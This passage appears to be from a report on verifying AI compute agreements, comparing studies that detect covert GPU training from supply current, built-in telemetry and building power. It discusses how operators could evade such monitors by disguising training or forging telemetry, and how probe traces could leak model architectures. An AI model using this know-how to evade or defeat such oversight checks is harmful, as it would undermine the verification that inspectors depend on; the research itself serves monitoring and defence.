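A high sampling rate adds little, since nearly all of the signal's power is below 20 kilohertz. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 96.6 percent accurate at the full rate, 92.1 percent at 76,000 samples per second and 94.6 percent at 38,000. Lowering the rate can't add information, so differences of two or three points are probably due to chance.

The $3 magnetic sensor that Maia and colleagues used can follow changes up to 47 kilohertz, so it is fast enough in principle. At 47,000 samples per second, it would take more than 1,000 samples during a 23-millisecond dip. It also measures steady current, which Gargiulo and Kulp's probe can't. But nobody has tested it for this purpose, and the low-rate traces were thinned-out versions of good recordings, so they don't show how a cheap sensor's noise or interference from neighbouring GPUs would affect the result.

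The price of the sensor may not matter much. Baker and colleagues cite a price of about $30,000 for an H100, so even a $1,500 probe would add only 5 percent. Installing the sensors and protecting them from tampering would probably cost more. Baker and colleagues estimate that accurate checks might need one sensor per chip, which means millions of devices.

Many large training servers also mount their GPUs on a shared board, without a separate power cable for each. Baker and colleagues say that measuring each chip precisely may require redesigning the server to fit an extra part between the chip and its power supply. They suggest one sensor per rack as a cheaper but less accurate option.

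### Checking for declared work instead

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs labelled examples of training. Scher and Thiergart had suggested another method, in which an inspector briefly gets access to the code, confirms that a GPU is doing approved work and records its power draw. From then on, the inspector watches only the power and investigates if it no longer resembles the recording.

Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 NVL with the same kind of probe, at about 200,000 samples per second. The GPU ran a language model with only 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling.

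He described each five-second window with 25 numbers and fitted an isolation forest to the windows from declared work. This method splits the windows at random values until each one is alone, and unusual windows take fewer splits to isolate. Suppose 99 windows have values between 10 and 12 on one measure, and another has a value of 30. A first split at a random value between 10 and 30 has a 90 percent chance of isolating the unusual window. The inspector flags any window that is easier to isolate than nearly all the declared ones.

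The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, although it was fitted without any examples of training. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from a separate day, with an alarm that went off when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The recordings contained 188 periods of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, during what was declared to be inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

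### What one false alarm in 8.8 hours means

During 8.8 hours of declared work, the GPU was idle for 8.35 hours and decoding for the other 28 minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm while the GPU was idle and none during decoding. But 28 minutes is too short to rule out a high false alarm rate, and Kimpson calculates that the decoding result is consistent with up to 6.3 false alarms per hour. The test day included no prefill.

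Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.35 hours, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 120 false alarms per hour, far too many for inspectors to investigate one by one. They would have to combine evidence from many GPUs or wait to see whether an alarm persisted, which would probably delay detection.

An alarm means only that the GPU was doing something undeclared, not necessarily training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

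The operator therefore has to declare everything the GPU does. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the model flagged every prefill window. An inspector would quickly notice that mistake, but a company that serves dozens of models to changing numbers of users would need many recordings, covering several days. In a smaller test with a reference from a few minutes of one decoding run, 29 percent of decoding windows from other days were flagged, compared with 11 percent from the rest of the same run.

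Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published traces and ran them on his own recordings. The version trained on ordinary examples mislabelled 2.4 percent of his prefill windows as training, while a version that had also learned from disguised training mislabelled all of them. On Gargiulo and Kulp's traces, his versions were 91 percent accurate, compared with 97 percent for the originals, so the rebuilding may explain some of these errors. Even so, a classifier that works well on one set of recordings can fail on ordinary work from the same model of GPU.

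Disguising training lowered detection in some of Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and corrupting the reference recordings lowered it in Kimpson's. A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore not be working, and Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with work that the inspector knows is training.

### Using the GPU's own readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the GPU's built-in telemetry instead of a probe. They read nine values once per second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, without noticeably slowing the GPU. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip, and on servers with up to eight GPUs.

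Their random forest was 98.2 percent accurate at detecting training from 30-second windows of readings. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. About 62 percent of the runs were training. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 percent of non-training windows as training, so it would wrongly flag about 30 of 1,000 GPUs doing only inference at any moment. An inspector could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more training.

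When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate whichever model they left out. Maia and colleagues' step classifier was only 61 to 83 percent accurate on unfamiliar GPU models. Much of the difference is probably due to the new classifier's coarser task, since a faster card shortens every step but still trains in the same three phases. Training on a variety of GPUs also helped, as classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data-centre GPUs.

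Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is inevitably conspicuous because the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as running inference on the same text. However, the monitor measures only power, not the number of tokens processed, and a GPU can use as much power processing long prompts as it does training. The pattern of power use over time is probably better evidence of training than the total.

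They also say their classifier recognised traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, during large training runs. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have relied on an indirect effect, such as changes in power while the GPUs wait for one another.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One H200 NVL | One H200 NVL | Nine GPU models |
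| Sensor | Current probe and oscilloscope | Current probe and oscilloscope | The GPU's own telemetry |
| Samples per second | About 10 million | About 200,000 | 1 |
| Distance | Around the supply wires | Around the supply wires | None, because the method uses software |
| Inspector needs | Access to the wires, labelled examples of all three kinds of work | Access to the wires, recordings of all declared work | Readings the operator can't alter, labelled examples |
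| Answer | Training, inference or non-AI work | Declared or undeclared work | Training or not |
| Main result | 97% accuracy on unseen models | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | 98.2% accuracy |

The main results aren't directly comparable because the studies addressed different questions and used different workloads. Both probe studies used hardware hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere.

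### Telemetry or a probe?

Telemetry makes sense when the person being monitored doesn't control the machine. A cloud company can read the telemetry of the GPUs it rents out, and a customer who controls only their own programs normally can't change those readings.

Monfared and colleagues point out that an operator with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and list three protections that inspectors would need: a tamper-resistant way to read the values, a cryptographic signature on them, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, say that the necessary tamper-resistant hardware and trusted firmware don't yet exist.

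An external probe avoids this problem because its readings never pass through the operator's hardware or software. But inspectors need the operator's permission to bring it into the building, and they must then make sure nobody moves or bypasses it. Baker and colleagues suggest sealed enclosures and cameras, with regular checks of a random sample of devices. Despite the extra work, a probe is the safer choice for an agreement between rival states, because the operator has the motive and the means to alter telemetry.

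Inspectors could also use both telemetry and an external meter. If the telemetry reported a steady 300 watts while the meter showed 600, they would know something was wrong without having to classify the work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that real agreements will rarely allow a probe on every GPU, so they looked for signs of training in a whole building's power. In large training runs, the GPUs calculate together and then exchange results, about once per second, which makes their power rise and fall together. A meter that takes two readings per second can track this pattern. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases, but only on simulated data. Other equipment whose power rises and falls at a similar rate would also trigger it.

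Power is less useful for measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the researchers write a machine's power as

P = rF + P₀

Power draw can be written as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power used by everything else, such as cooling. Because r varies with the work, the same power is consistent with different amounts of computation. Calculations based on measurements from A100 GPUs give 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format as a deliberately cautious upper limit on the hidden work that a power reading alone could fail to rule out. With the strictest extra conditions, including the right to re-run the declared work, the limit falls to 0.059 times, or about 6 percent.

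Monfared and colleagues propose a way for an inspector to check whether a GPU is busy without trusting its telemetry or its host computer. The inspector sends the GPU a calculation of known difficulty and times the reply, which takes longer if the GPU is busy with other work. The method needs no probe, but some versions use a lot of power and take capacity away from the GPU's real work.

### What the probe reveals to the inspector

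A probe that can recognise training may also reveal the network's architecture. Kimpson's probe and the sensor that Maia and colleagues used to recover architectures both measured the current in a GPU's power cable, and Kimpson's probe took about four times as many samples per second. An inspector who had recorded the declared work would also have some of the labelled traces that such an attack needs.

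Lowering the sampling rate wouldn't solve the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked at 38,000 samples per second, but Maia and colleagues' attack, which recorded 30 samples for an average activation on a Titan V, would still get about 24 at that rate. Nobody has yet reported recovering a language model's architecture from recordings like these. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, and Kimpson has too, so other researchers could try.

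Telemetry reveals less, but Rahman and Tajdari go too far in calling it "privacy-preserving". The readings contain no weights or training data, yet the Energon attack used only power and temperature to pick a language model's family from a short list. Memory use is even more direct evidence, since 16 gigabytes of 16-bit weights is about eight billion weights. A meter for the whole building probably reveals the least, because it combines the power of many GPUs and misses individual steps.

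The operator also has to trust the sensors, which Baker and colleagues warn could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They recommend that both sides agree on a simple, open design and that the operator be allowed to inspect the sensors. The sensors could stay disconnected from the internet, and inspectors could read the records on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

A sealed device could also analyse the trace itself and report only whether the work matches the declaration. For each five-second window, it would reduce about a million of Kimpson's samples to 25 numbers and then to a single yes or no, or one bit, for a total of 17,280 bits per day. If the device secretly used those bits to leak data, it would need about 20,000 years to send the weights of an eight-billion-weight model, but only about 20 minutes to send the 232 bits that describe a sequence of 100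 layers. Limiting the output therefore protects the weights well but does little to protect the architecture, so the operator would still need to examine the device's design.

Monitoring also limits how far operators can protect themselves against thieves, because a data centre that hid its power signal completely would hide it from the inspector too. An agreement would have to keep the signal readable at the inspector's probe while stopping anyone else from measuring it. Locked rooms and shielded buildings can do this, but disguising the work inside the GPU can't, because it changes the signal the inspector reads as well.

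The operator may still have to reveal some secrets. To make a trustworthy reference recording, the inspector has to confirm that the GPU is doing only the declared work, which in Scher and Thiergart's proposal requires temporary access to the code. An honest operator would also have to show the inspectors the trace, the code or both after every unexplained alarm, because a sealed device that reports only "undeclared" gives the operator no way to prove what the GPU was doing.
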